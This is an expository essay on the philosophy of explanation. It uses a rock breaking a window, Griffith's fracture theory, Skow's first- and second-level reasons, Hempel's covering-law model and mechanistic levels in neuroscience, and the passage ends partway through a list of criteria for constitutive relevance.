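# Levels of mechanistic explanation: what explains a phenomenon and what only explains its explainers

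## Why-questions, explainers and the meanings of "level"

Philosophers who study explanation ask what it takes for one fact to explain another, and how different explanations of a single event fit together. Many, including Skow (2017) in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*, start from the idea that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. Much of the subject concerns "levels" of explanation. A biologist may explain an animal's behaviour by what the animal remembers, by the activity of a region of its brain, or by the chemistry of its synapses. It is not obvious whether these explanations compete, whether each explains the behaviour in its own right, or whether the chemistry explains only why the memory has the effect it has.

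A broken window raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Someone throws a rock, the rock hits the window, and the window breaks. A person who wants to know why it broke might hear any of these facts in reply:

- Someone threw a rock at it.
- The rock still had a good deal of momentum when it reached the pane.
- The pane was brittle.
- The bonds between the atoms of the glass have a certain strength, and the pane contained tiny cracks.
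- Moving bodies and stressed solids obey the laws of mechanics.

All of them are true, and each would satisfy somebody. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, point out that a why-question can have several correct, complementary answers. If lightning started a bushfire, a discarded match probably did not, but climate change may also help explain the same fire. Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026), in *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, list such answers for the sinking of the Titanic, including the iceberg, the poor rivets and the crew's hurry to finish the voyage. The list by itself does not show how the answers relate to the event or to each other. In the window case they clearly relate to the event in different ways, because the throw led to the breakage within a second, whereas the pane had been brittle for years without breaking.

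### What each fact contributes

The *phenomenon* is whatever someone wants explained. Here it is an event, the window's breaking, but it can also be a capacity or a pattern of behaviour, such as the heart's capacity to pump blood. An *explainer* is any fact or entity that someone cites in an explanation, however good or bad the explanation is.

The throw is a *cause*, an event that brought about the breakage. The rock's momentum on arrival is also a cause, produced by the throw and closer to the effect. Philosophers disagree about what causation is, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists proposals including contact between things, dependence of the effect on the cause, and regular succession. The examples here count as causes under any of these proposals.

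Brittleness is a *background condition*, a standing circumstance without which the cause would not have had its effect. The open shutters are another.

Why glass is brittle was a puzzle until about a century ago. An estimate from the strength of atomic bonds alone gives a breaking stress of around 10 gigapascals, but a piece of glass normally breaks at about 70 megapascals, less than a hundredth of that. DoITPoMS's *When do atomic bonds break?*, a teaching page on materials, traces the error to the assumption that all the bonds across a plane give way at once. In fact they break a few at a time, at the tip of a growing crack. The British engineer A. A. Griffith worked out the consequences in 1921, and Suo (2016), in *The Griffith Paper*, reconstructs the argument as a piece of energy accounting. A longer crack has more surface, which costs energy, but it also relieves some of the strain in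 the glass, which releases energy. For a sheet of unit thickness under a stress σ, with a crack of length 2a, the energy relative to an uncracked sheet is

U(a) = 4γa − πσ²a²/E

where γ is the energy needed per unit area of new surface and E measures the stiffness of the glass. While the crack is short, the cost of new surface outweighs the gain and the crack does not grow. Once a exceeds 2γE/(πσ²), every further bit of growth lowers the total energy, and the crack runs. The same condition, solved for stress, gives the strength of a sheet with a given crack:

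σ_c = √(2γE/(πa))

Strength should therefore be inversely proportional to the square root of crack length. Griffith cut cracks of different lengths into glass and measured the stress at which each sample broke. A crack of 3.8 millimetres reduced the strength to 6.0 megapascals and one of 22.6 millimetres reduced it to 2.5. The product σ_c√a stayed between 0.25 and 0.27 (in megapascals times the square root of a metre) across all four samples. With that constant, the ordinary strength of 70 megapascals corresponds to flaws a few hundredths of a millimetre long.

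The pane is brittle *in virtue of* its cracks and bonds. Philosophers call facts of this kind *grounds* and distinguish them from causes, such as the throw that causes the breakage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Grounding* (2014) gives the example of truck drivers who are on strike in virtue of picketing. The causes of their strike lie earlier, in how the employer has handled deductions and benefits. The same encyclopedia's *Metaphysical Explanation* gives an example closer to the window, a vase that is fragile because of its microstructure. Causes and grounds are easy to confuse. Craver, in *Levels* (2015), retells the philosopher Paul Churchland's story of a cookbook that says microwaves excite the molecules in soup, which then rub together and heat it by friction. The cookbook treats the heat as a later effect of the molecules' motion, but the soup's temperature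 consists in the mean energy of that motion. Likewise, a scratch from last winter may have caused one of the cracks in the pane, while the crack is part of what the pane's weakness consists in.

Griffith's relation between crack length and strength is a *law*, or at least functions as one, because it is a general statement that applies to this pane and any other. It is not an event or a part of the pane. A *mechanism* is a set of parts whose activities, arranged in space and time, together produce or make up the phenomenon. Here the rock bends the pane, stress concentrates at the tip of a crack, the bonds there break one after another, and the crack crosses the glass. According to the Open Encyclopedia, a request for a mechanism can be for the causes that led up to something or for the parts that make it work. The explanation of the broken window includes some of both.

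### Three orderings that share a word

People call some of these facts "higher-level" than others, but "level" has several senses. Craver recommends asking, for each use of the word, what kinds of things are being sorted and what relation puts one above another. Three answers matter for the window.

One ordering sorts facts by the *order of explaining*. If the throw is a reason why the window broke, the throw is a first-level explainer of the breakage. A fact that explains why the throw explains the breakage is a second-level explainer. These terms adapt Skow's "first-level reasons" and "second-level reasons". "First" means closest to the phenomenon, not lowest. The definition of a second-level explainer allows the same fact to be a first-level explainer too.

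*Composition* sorts things by part and whole. The pane contains a region around the crack, that region contains bonded atoms, and the atoms have parts too. Parts are never larger than their wholes, but composition doesn't order things by size, since the rock is smaller than the pane and isn't part of it. Mechanists, who explain a whole by its organized parts, also pick out the *components*, the parts whose activity contributes to what the whole does. The bonds at the tip of the crack are components, but an atom in a far corner of the pane probably isn't.

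Levels of *description* rank accounts of the same system by how much they leave out. Griffith's treatment of cracks, for example, leaves out the stress right at the tip, which is very hard to calculate. The small zone where the difficulty arises stays the same as the crack advances, so the energy accounting can replace it with a single quantity, the surface energy. An atom-by-atom simulation would describe the same crack in more detail. Levels of description are easy to produce, as Robertson and Wilson remark, since dropping a decimal place already yields a new one. A level of description must meet some further condition to be useful for explanation.

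The best-known scheme of this third kind comes from the vision researcher David Marr, who introduces it in his book *Vision* (1982) with the example of a supermarket cash register. The *computational* level concerns what the device does and why. The register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. The *algorithmic* level concerns how the device represents numbers and what procedure it uses to get from input to output. For instance, it might use Arabic numerals, add from the right and carry. The *implementation* level concerns the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register's transistors, and two engineers built a machine out of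 Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, that runs the standard unbeatable algorithm for tic-tac-toe.

Marr's first version of the scheme, in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), had four levels instead of three, with the choice of particular mechanisms between the algorithm and the hardware. In both versions the levels are only loosely related, and a phenomenon may need explaining at one level and not at another. The afterimage from staring at a light bulb has mainly to do with the physical machinery of the eye. But few people would accept an explanation of the Necker cube (a line drawing that flips between two apparent orientations) that left out the two three-dimensional interpretations the drawing allows. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies Marr's scheme to language models, with the training objective at the top and artificial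 neurons and circuits at the bottom.

Craver reads Marr's levels as different descriptions of one whole system, so the cash register that adds is the same object that contains the transistors. Readers often take the levels for a series of ever smaller things instead. Mace and colleagues conclude that neuroscientists can look for the implementation of an algorithm at any scale, in single cells or in whole circuits, because "implementation" does not mean the smallest parts.

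The pane's brittleness shows that the three orderings can differ. In the order of explaining, brittleness is one step behind the throw. It explains why throwing a rock at this window broke it, when the same throw would at most have dented a steel plate. In composition, brittleness belongs to the whole pane, alongside the breakage and above the cracks and bonds. A step back in explaining is therefore not always a step down into the parts. Neither position determines how detailed the description has to be. "It breaks at 70 megapascals" describes the pane more precisely than "it was brittle", but neither mentions a part.

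The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. The first few bonds to break at the tip of the crack are among the smallest parts of the pane, but their breaking is one of the causes that link the throw to the glass on the floor, so it is a candidate for a first-level explainer. The laws of mechanics have a place in the order of explanation, though they are neither wholes nor parts.

Sometimes the order of explanation matches the order of size. The cracks and bonds in a pane explain its brittleness, and the brittleness explains why the throw broke the window, so tracing the explanation back also leads to smaller things. But it takes a separate argument to show that the bonds are the real explanation of the breakage because they are at the smallest scale.

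Some philosophers would rather stop using the word "level". Eronen (2015), in *Levels of Organization*, argues that scale and composition can explain everything biologists expect levels to explain. Craver's later paper *Defending Levels* calls such proposals an overreaction and proposes keeping the different senses of the word but distinguishing them. For the window, it makes little difference who is right, as long as anyone who speaks of a level says which ordering they mean.

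### Hempel's covering-law model

Much of the modern discussion reacts to a theory that has no levels of explainers. Carl Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (1965) gives the fullest statement of this theory, the deductive-nomological or *covering-law* model. It treats an explanation as an argument whose premises are true and include a law that the argument needs, and whose conclusion follows from them and describes the phenomenon. Suppose the pane has a crack 10 millimetres long and the blow, treated for simplicity as a steady pull across the crack, puts the glass under 5 megapascals. By Griffith's relation, a sheet with such a crack fails at about 3.7 megapascals, so the pane breaks. On Hempel's view, this argument explains the breakage because it shows that the breakage was to be expected, given the circumstances and the laws. An accidental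 generalization cannot serve as the law. In Hempel's example, even if every member of a certain school board is bald, membership does not explain anyone's baldness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* recounts the philosopher Michael Scriven's objection that someone can explain why an inkwell tipped over by saying that a knee hit the desk and caused it to tip, without citing any law. Hempel replied that anyone who says "caused" here tacitly claims that some law connects such impacts with such spills.

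Hempel's model has a well-known difficulty with causes. One can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the height of the sun, but the shadow does not explain the pole's height. The model also does not distinguish between different ways a premise might explain something. In the window example, the blow, the crack and Griffith's relation are all premises needed to deduce the breakage, and the model does not mark any of them as explaining it differently from the rest. Someone who thinks that the throw explains the breakage and the law does not, or that the bonds explain it more truly than the throw does, has to draw distinctions that Hempel did not. Which facts about the window are first-level explainers of its breaking? And can details about its cracks and bonds help to explain the breakage without being first-level explainers?

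## Skow's distinction between first-level and second-level reasons

According to Skow, a fact can belong in a good explanation of an event without being a reason why the event happened. He bases this claim on a theory he defends in *Reasons Why* (2016), that every reason why an event occurred is either a cause or a ground of it. When a bomb explodes because someone lit the fuse, lighting the fuse is a cause of the explosion. When a room gets warmer because the mean kinetic energy of its air molecules goes up, the increase in energy is a ground of the warming, not a cause. Skow's 2017 article defends a simplified version of the theory that leaves out grounds.

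Skow prefers to call this a theory of reasons, not a theory of explanation. Pincock (2017) reports in a review of *Reasons Why* that Skow thinks of explaining as something people do with words, whereas a scientist who asks why the dinosaurs died out wants an answer, however anyone words it. One reason they died out is that a comet or asteroid hit the Earth. According to Väyrynen (2019), in *Reasons Why in Normative Explanation*, Skow requires a complete answer to list all the reasons why the event happened and nothing else. This is a strong condition, because people who explain things usually mention much besides causes and grounds.

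Skow adds that causes and grounds are reasons *because* they are causes and grounds. The throw is a reason why the window broke, and it is a reason because it caused the breakage. Pincock observes that Skow gives no direct argument for this stronger claim, though it makes the theory simpler.

### Reasons why something is a reason

In Skow's terms, a first-level reason is a reason why an event occurred, and a second-level reason is a reason why some fact is a first-level reason. The two are easy to confuse because "why?" can ask for either. In *What are we asking when we ask why?* (2016), a blog post, Skow imagines telling a child that the lights came on because he flipped the switch. The child asks "Why?" The child may want to know why he flipped the switch, and then the answer is an earlier cause, such as the room being dark. Or the child may want to know why flipping a switch makes lights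 come on, and then the answer is a second-level reason, which has to do with the wiring. In the window example, the thrower's bad temper would likewise be an earlier cause, not a second-level reason.

Skow's standard example is a match that lights when someone strikes it. The striking is a first-level reason. The oxygen in the room is a second-level reason, since it is a reason why the striking is a reason why the match lit. In the 2016 book and the 2017 article, Skow says the oxygen is also a reason why the match lit, so it belongs to both levels.

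His central thesis is that a second-level reason *need not* be a first-level reason as well, and for this he needs a different case. Jill throws a rock at a window. Joan sticks out her mitt and catches it, and the window stays intact. Joan's catch is a reason why the window stayed intact. It is a reason only because Jill threw the rock, for otherwise the window would not have needed Joan's help. Yet nobody would say that the window stayed intact because Jill threw a rock at it. Jill's throw is therefore a second-level reason and nothing more. (Many philosophers use cases of this sort to argue that a cause of a cause need not be a cause of the final effect.)

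The Jill and Joan case is persuasive because readers need little theory to see the result. It shows that a fact can be a reason at one level without being a reason at the other, but not how often this happens or for which kinds of fact.

Skow thinks that they always come apart for laws of nature. Suppose he drops a rock from 1 metre and it hits the ground at 4.4 metres per second. When air resistance is negligible and the drop is short, the impact speed s depends on the height d by the law

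s = √(2dg)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. (The law follows from setting the energy the rock loses in height, mgd, equal to the energy it gains in motion, ½ms². The mass m cancels.) For a drop of 1 metre the formula gives √19.6, or about 4.4. The drop from 1 metre is a first-level reason why the rock landed at that speed. The law is a reason why a drop from that height is a reason for that speed. But on Skow's view it is not a reason why the rock landed at 4.4 metres per second, because a law is neither a cause of the landing nor a ground of it.

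Skow holds that laws are second-level reasons and never first-level reasons, but he argues directly only for the first claim. On one common approach to causation, a cause produces its effect in virtue of laws that connect the two. If so, some law is always a reason why the cause is a cause. Skow also holds that whatever makes something a cause thereby makes it a reason, so the law is also a reason why the cause is a reason, which makes it a second-level reason. He admits that he has no direct argument for the second claim, and instead asks why anyone should think that laws are first-level reasons. People do sense that laws explain something, but he believes he has accounted for this by letting laws explain why causes explain their effects.

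### Answers and good responses

An obvious reason to think that laws are first-level reasons is that people cite them when answering why-questions. Someone walks in as the rock lands, reads 4.4 metres per second off a measuring device and asks why the rock hit the ground at that speed. Skow replies that he dropped it from 1 metre and that impact speed depends on height by the formula above, and the visitor is satisfied. If the reply answered the question, then the law, as part of the reply, would seem to be part of the answer.

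Skow denies the last step, because a good response to a question can contain more than the answer, or something else altogether. Suppose Sally asks whether Caleb is coming to the party, and someone says, "He's sick." This is helpful, but the only possible answers to Sally's question are yes and no. The speaker has answered the question Sally would have asked next, why Caleb isn't coming, and left her to infer the "no". The meaning of a question determines what counts as an answer, but a good response depends on what a cooperative speaker would say in the circumstances, and cooperative speakers anticipate follow-up questions.

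In the reply about the rock, "I dropped it from 1 metre" answers the visitor's question. The formula answers the further question of why a drop from 1 metre should lead to a speed of 4.4 metres per second, which the visitor has not asked yet.

This gives Skow a new account of where Hempel's covering-law model goes wrong. Hempel was right that laws have a role in explanation, but he treated second-level reasons as if they were first-level reasons. The mistake is a natural one, because good responses so often include laws that an answer without one seems incomplete. Skow doesn't claim that Hempel reached it from an explicit premise about levels.

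Skow's blog post applies the distinction to a case with more mathematics in it. The spruce budworm eats the leaves of balsam firs in eastern Canada. Its numbers usually stay low, but from time to time they explode, and the budworms can then kill all the firs in a forest in about four years. A standard model describes how the population X changes over time:

dX/dt = rX(1 − X/k) − X²/(1 + X²)

The first term stands for reproduction, with growth rate r and a maximum sustainable population k. The second term stands for the budworms that birds eat. Some values of r give two stable population sizes, one low and one high, with an unstable size between them. As the forest grows, r rises, and the low stable size and the unstable one move towards each other until both vanish. The population then climbs quickly to the high stable size, the only one left. If k is 10, for example, the low stable size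 vanishes when r passes about 0.56, and the population rises from about 1.1 to about 7.7 in the model's units.

Skow's answer is that the budworm population exploded because the forest grew beyond a critical size. The equation is not part of the answer, because an equation cannot cause budworms to multiply. But someone who heard only the answer would have good reason to doubt it, since forests grow slowly and the explosion is sudden. The model removes the doubt by showing how a small change in the forest can have such a large effect. Skow therefore thinks scientists need models to know that their answers are correct, and why.

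The party example gives Skow weaker support than the budworm example does. A yes-or-no question has only two possible answers, and "He's sick" is clearly neither. A why-question has no such short list, and one must already know what a reason is to say what belongs in the answer. Lawler (2019), in *Levels of Reasons Why and Answers to Why Questions*, goes further and argues that a complete answer can include second-level reasons even if Skow is right about which reasons are first-level and which are second-level.

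### Explanations that seem to cite no causes

Skow uses both distinctions against philosophers who believe that some explanations of events are not causal. One of their best examples is the geneticist R. A. Fisher's explanation of why there are about as many men as women. Every child has one father and one mother, so if a population has 60 men and 40 women who together have 120 children, the men average 2 children each and the women 3. Parents who tend to have daughters will then have more grandchildren than parents who tend to have sons. The tendency to have daughters spreads, and the numbers move back towards equality. If women are in the majority, the reverse happens.

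The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 1983 that Fisher's argument is not a causal explanation. A causal explanation would describe an earlier state of the population and the forces that led from it to the present one. Fisher's argument shows that the ratio would have ended up near 1:1 from almost any starting point, whatever the actual history was.

Skow replies that Sober has looked for the wrong cause. The exact ratio in the year 1000 is too specific to be a cause of today's ratio, because nearly any other ratio would have led to the same result. A better candidate is the fact that the population was never all male or all female. This appeals to *proportionality*, the demand that a cause be described with exactly as much detail as the effect depends on. Fisher's explanation did not offer this fact but a set of conditionals of the form "if the ratio had been such and such, it would still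 be 1:1 now". Skow classes these conditionals as second-level reasons, because they explain why it was enough that the ratio was never extreme. Nobody would believe that such a weak condition was the reason without also hearing why, so a good response has to include the conditionals.

The reply works only for someone who accepts that causes must be proportional to their effects. If the exact ratio in the year 1000 was a cause, Fisher's explanation leaves out the causes Sober had in mind, and Sober's description of it looks more accurate.

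Marc Lange's examples are harder for the theory to handle, because the fact connecting cause and effect in them is a truth of mathematics. Jane has 23 strawberries and three children and fails to divide the strawberries equally among them. Lange says in an interview with *3:16 AM* that she failed because success was mathematically impossible, since 3 does not go into 23 evenly. It makes no difference how she handed them out. Lange similarly explains why nobody managed to walk across each of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once. Such a walk enters every landmass as often as it leaves it, except where it starts and ends, so at most two landmasses can have an odd number of bridges, but in Königsberg all four did.

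Skow treats both cases as he treats the dropped rock. By Lawler's account of his view, the only reasons why Jane failed are that she had three children and that she had 23 strawberries. The arithmetical fact is a reason why those two facts are reasons. Skow concedes that an audience would find those two reasons alone unsatisfying, and he thinks that is why a good response includes the arithmetic. He likewise counts the layout of the bridges as a cause of the walker's failure and the theorem about networks as a second-level reason.

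Lange can accept that the number of strawberries is a cause and still object, because he thinks that how an explanation works determines whether it is causal. In a passage that Skow (2017) quotes in *Of Strawberries and Energy Conservation*, Lange says that a non-causal explanation may happen to identify causes but does not get its explanatory power from doing so. In the strawberry case, that power would come from the impossibility of dividing 23 evenly by 3. This directly challenges Skow's claim that causes are reasons because they are causes. Skow says he is "quite taken" by Lange's idea, and he rewrites his theory so that a case of this kind, if there were one, would refute it.

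He then denies that the strawberries or the bridges are such a case. Even if a theorem guarantees that the cause will have its effect, he says, what makes the cause a reason is still that it is a cause. Lange seems to need a principle of overriding, on which a mathematical fact that secures the connection replaces causation as what makes the cause a reason. According to Pincock, Skow answers in his 2016 book with an imaginary case, adapted from the philosopher John Hawthorne, in which the conditions for overriding are met and yet the cause is a reason because it is a cause. If this case is possible, the general principle is false, but Lange could still maintain that causation has no part in explaining Jane's failure in particular.

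### Where the facts about the window belong

In *Causation, Explanation, and the Metaphysics of Aspect* (2018), Skow classifies one fact much like those about the window, the fragility of a glass that breaks when something strikes it. He says the fragility is a reason why the fact that something struck the glass is a reason why it broke, but is not itself a reason why it broke. In 2016, by contrast, he put background conditions at both levels. The other entries in the table below apply his definitions but are not his own.

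| Fact | Kind of fact | By the 2016 theory | By the 2018 theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone threw a rock, and it hit the pane | cause | first-level | first-level |
| Bonds parted along a surface right across the pane | ground | first-level | first-level |
| The pane was brittle | background condition | both levels | second-level only |
| The pane already had cracks, and bonds of a certain strength | background condition | both levels | second-level only |
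| Griffith's relation and the laws of mechanics hold | law | second-level only | second-level only |

Two rows concern the small parts of the glass, and they are classified differently. When the window breaks, bonds part all the way across the pane. The window's breaking consists in this, much as a room's warming consists in an increase in molecular energy. The parting of the bonds is therefore a ground of the breakage and a reason why the window broke. Someone might instead count the parting of the first few bonds as a cause of the rest, but causes are first-level reasons too.

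The strength of the bonds a minute before the throw, by contrast, cannot be what the breaking consists in, because the window was not breaking then. It resembles the oxygen around the match. On Skow's distinction, then, a fact about small parts can be merely a second-level reason, but not every such fact is. That depends on whether the fact is a cause, a ground, a standing condition or a law, not on the size of the things involved.

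Whether the cracks and the brittleness explain the breakage itself depends on which version of the theory is right. In 2016, Skow saw no difference between causes and background conditions that would justify treating them differently. Many philosophers think a background condition is just a cause that people are ignoring in a particular conversation. By 2018 he had found a difference. In his view, only events can cause anything, and background conditions are states.

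Skow uses grammar to distinguish events from states. Verbs such as "throw", "hit" and "explode" usually have a progressive form, as in "someone was throwing a rock". Verbs that describe what a thing is like usually don't, so "the pane was being brittle" is not good English. Skow knows that this test has exceptions, and a more reliable one is whether the verb fits into "one thing it did was ...". One thing the rock did was hit the pane, but it makes no sense to say that one thing the pane did was be brittle. An event happens when something does something, and otherwise there is only a state.

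One objection is that people do say "the window broke because the glass was cracked", and that this can be true. Skow discusses a parallel example. Jones strikes a match, which throws off sparks like a firework instead of lighting. Smith asks why the match sparkled, and Jones says that it has a coating of compound X. Smith saw Jones strike the match, so she does not need to be told about that. According to Skow, her question was short for "Why did the match sparkle *as a result of being struck*?", and Jones correctly answered the longer question. The coating is a second-level reason, and the exchange does not make it a first-level one.

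The same treatment suits the window quite well. People who saw the rock hit the pane and expected the pane to survive want to know why such a small rock broke it, so they can be told about the crack. But a landlord who hasn't heard about the rock, if told only that the glass was cracked, would probably conclude wrongly that the pane had given way by itself.

Some of the support for the later view does not depend on verbs. Väyrynen independently says that a match's dryness does not help cause it to light, but only enables the striking to do so. Moral philosophers recognise a similar role. If someone promised to rake the leaves, the promise is a reason why they ought to rake them. It would not be a reason if another person had extracted it by threats, but according to the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, the absence of threats is not a further reason to rake the leaves. Väyrynen also objects, however,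 that Skow offers no general theory of second-level reasons, so his classification of the oxygen is undefended.

The argument from grammar has drawn more criticism. Reviewing the 2018 book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, the reviewer points out that most philosophers of causation allow states to be causes, and doubts that English grammar is a good guide to the causal structure of the world. English may have its verb forms for other reasons, such as historical accident, and Skow does not examine other languages. Paolini Paoletti (2023), in *Causes Versus Background Conditions*, keeps an objective distinction between causes and background conditions but draws it differently. He proposes that a background condition works by preventing something that would otherwise have prevented the effect, though he has to deal with the worry that such conditions are really indirect causes.

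The restriction to events also creates a problem for Skow's own earlier examples. That Jane *had* 23 strawberries, that the bridges *had* a certain layout and that the sex ratio *was* never extreme all look like states. If states are never causes, these facts can't be the causes that Skow took them to be in his replies to Lange and Sober. He can partly avoid the problem because the 2018 book also denies that failures are events, which would put Jane's failure outside a theory about why events happen. But then the theory would no longer explain what is right about Lange's example, and in 2017 Skow thought it did.

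The momentum of the rock raises a smaller version of this problem. It seemed an obvious cause of the breakage, but "the rock had momentum" describes a state. Skow would have to say that the cause was the rock's *hitting* the pane, and that its momentum is a reason why the hit broke the glass. This is quite different from how people usually talk about collisions. The evidence for leaving the state of the glass out of the first level is therefore weaker than the evidence about Jill's throw, and the 2016 position, which puts the cracks at both levels, remains reasonable.

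### Are laws only second-level reasons?

Skow's classification of laws did not change between 2016 and 2018, but others have objected to it. Lawler lists Baumgartner, Pincock and Lange among the philosophers who dispute his use of the levels. Baumgartner's 2017 review of the 2016 book is titled *Reasons without argument*. That criticism is fair on this point, since Skow himself says he has no direct argument that laws are not first-level reasons.

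Pincock objects to Skow's criticism of James Woodward, who holds that a cause is, roughly, something one could change in order to change the effect. Woodward's explanations include a generalization that describes how the effect varies with the cause. Skow says that this confuses the levels in much the same way as Hempel's model did. Pincock finds this criticism uncharitable. He reads Woodward as holding that nothing is a cause by itself. For the throw to be a cause of the breakage, some further fact must hold, such as a regularity that connects how hard people throw rocks with what happens to windows. If that regularity is part of what causing *is*, it is reasonable to count it as part of the reason why the window broke. Woodward would then have a different view from Skow's about first-level reasons, without confusing the levels.

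Pincock suggests that the disagreement is easier to see if we treat causes and effects as contrasts. Suppose that throwing the rock hard, rather than tossing it gently, is the reason the window broke rather than stayed intact. Skow can accept these contrasts, and says he would adopt them if the best theory of causation required it. He would still say that the contrast between the hard throw and the gentle toss is the whole reason. For Woodward, that contrast is a reason only in combination with the regularity.

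Skow can reply that Pincock has described a second-level reason. If the throw would not be a cause without the regularity, then the regularity is a reason why the throw is a cause. It does not automatically follow that the regularity is part of the reason why the window broke, as the case of Jill and Joan shows. A comparison from outside the debate supports him. Part of what it is for Ann to be an aunt is that she has a niece or nephew, but the niece or nephew is not part of Ann. In the same way, a regularity could be part of what it is for the throw to be a cause without being part of the throw.

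This reply shows that Pincock's conclusion does not follow from his premise alone, but not that the conclusion is false. Skow assumes that the reason is the throw, while Pincock's Woodward takes it to be the throw together with the regularity. The definitions of the two levels are compatible with either view, because both use the notion of "a reason why" and neither specifies what a reason consists of. Pincock says that he does not see how to adjudicate the dispute, and he is right that an accusation of confusion won't settle it.

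Whether regularities are parts of first-level reasons matters for facts about the parts of the glass as well as for laws. A rock thrown at a given speed breaks some panes and bounces off others, so an accurate regularity has to mention the condition of the pane, perhaps through Griffith's relation between crack length and strength. If regularities are parts of first-level reasons, the length of the cracks could become part of the reason why the window broke, even if a crack is a state and no state is a cause. To resist this, Skow would have to insist that the throw needs the regularity in order to be a reason, but that the regularity is not part of that reason.

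## The mechanist view: the organized parts explain the whole

Skow's theory is about why events happen. Mechanists more often want to know how something does what it regularly does, such as how a kidney keeps the concentration of the blood steady. Their view became a major topic in the philosophy of science around 2000, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, it grew largely out of case studies of twentieth-century biology. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver gave a much-cited statement of it in 2000, and William Bechtel developed a similar one. In their view, we explain a capacity by describing the organized entities, such as cells or molecules, and the activities that lead regularly from starting conditions to finishing conditions.

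In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich use the example of a small roundworm, *C. elegans*, which backs away when something touches its head. Receptors on the head turn the pressure into an electrical signal in certain sensory neurons, including one called ALML. The signal passes through networks of other neurons to the motor neurons, which make the muscles contract. The explanation mentions the whole worm, its muscles and neurons, and the ions that carry the signal.

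The arrangement of the parts matters too. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, contrast mechanisms with aggregates, whose properties are sums of the properties of their parts. The concentration of a fluid stays the same when its particles change places, but swapping a mechanism's parts around usually stops it from working. For example, two toothpicks can catapult a raisin when they are stacked, though neither can do it alone.

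Mechanists accept that some explanations do not describe parts. They follow the philosopher Wesley Salmon in separating *etiological* explanations, which cite earlier causes, from *constitutive* ones, which describe what happens inside the phenomenon. *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) illustrates the difference with a balloon that pops because someone has been heating it with a hair dryer. The heating and the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, are enough to explain why the balloon popped, with no reference to molecules. But the law only restates mathematically that gases expand when heated, so explaining why they do requires describing their molecules.

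The same distinction applies to the window. The cracks and bonds ground the pane's brittleness, so they are first-level explainers of its *capacity* to break. That alone does not make them first-level explainers of this particular breakage, and mechanists can agree with Skow that the throw explains that. Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the two sides are explaining different phenomena.

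### Levels inside a single mechanism

For mechanists, one activity is at a lower level than another if and only if it is a component of the other, so levels in this sense exist only within a particular mechanism. Craver's standard example starts with a mouse learning its way around a water maze. Its hippocampus, a region of the brain, contributes by forming a map of the surroundings. It does this partly by strengthening the connections between its cells, a process called long-term potentiation. This strengthening depends on NMDA receptors, molecules in the membrane of the receiving cell.

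These levels apply only to spatial memory. Povich and Craver remark that it makes no sense to ask whether hippocampi are at a higher level than horses, because neither is a component of the other and no mechanism contains both. Stars and starfish have different kinds of parts, and one can find out how many levels each has only by investigating it. This rules out Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam's older picture, in which all of nature falls into about six layers, from elementary particles up to societies.

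Povich and Craver place each part at a lower level than the whole, but not all the parts taken together. A single receptor is at a lower level than the synapse that contains it, but all the synapse's parts together, organized as they are, are just the synapse at another level of description.

The NMDA receptor lets calcium into the receiving cell only when the sending cell has released glutamate and the receiving cell is already active. Otherwise a magnesium ion blocks the channel. This explains a good deal about the synapse. The magnesium block is part of what makes up the connection's capacity to strengthen when both cells are active together. The opening of the receptor also helps explain why a particular connection became stronger. Povich and Craver point out that the role of the opening depends on how one describes the phenomenon. The opening is part of the whole process of strengthening,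 but it is one of the causes of the strengthened synapse at the end.

One level up, the magnesium ion matters less directly. The map depends on which connections become stronger, and therefore on the rule that cells active together become more strongly connected. Any molecule that made connections follow the same rule would presumably have worked as well. Higher still, the rule is only one of many factors that affect the mouse's route through the water.

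Mechanists disagree about whether the receptor explains the memory or only the synapse. Craver thinks that relevance carries over from one level to the next. The contraction of a pool player's arm muscle, unlike the player's hair, contributes to the team's victory because it contributes to the winning shot. By this reasoning, the receptor is also a component of spatial memory. Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen say instead that successively lower mechanisms "account for different phenomena", so scientists build a cascade of explanations, none of which replaces the one above it. The receptor would then explain the strengthening of the synapse, the strengthening would explain the map, and the map would explain the route.

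The two answers are compatible if a component of something need not be part of its explanation. But Craver's 2007 book *Explaining the Brain* requires a good constitutive explanation to describe all and only the relevant components. If relevance carries over from one level to the next, a good explanation of the memory includes the receptor and the receptor's own relevant parts.

### Bottoming out

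Scientists do not keep dividing things forever. Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, describe the eye at several levels. The eye turns light into signals in the optic nerve, and rod cells in its retina respond to light. Inside a rod, light activates the molecule rhodopsin, which sets off a series of chemical reactions. These lower the concentration of a substance that keeps sodium channels open, so the channels close and the cell's voltage changes. A textbook on vision may stop there, although a chemist could ask how rhodopsin changes shape.

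Mechanists call the stopping point *bottoming out*, a phrase Craver and Bechtel use in two senses. In principle, a mechanism bottoms out in items that contain no further mechanisms. In practice, an investigation bottoms out when investigators reach entities and activities they regard as unproblematic, or lack the tools to go further. Most investigations cover only a few levels.

In the practical sense, the bottom depends on the field. An ion channel may be a starting point for someone who studies memory and a research problem for someone who studies proteins. When a field stops at channels, this shows only that it can do its work without facts about their atoms, perhaps because of its interests or its instruments. Those facts may still help explain memory.

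### Which parts count

Only some of the worm's parts contribute to its backing away from a touch. Mechanists call the relation between a contributing part and the behaviour of the whole *constitutive relevance*, and Craver's 2007 book offers a test for it, *mutual manipulability*. The activity of something is constitutively relevant to what a whole does if:

1. the thing is a part of the whole;
2. some change to its activity would change what the whole does;
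3. some change to what the whole does would change its activity.

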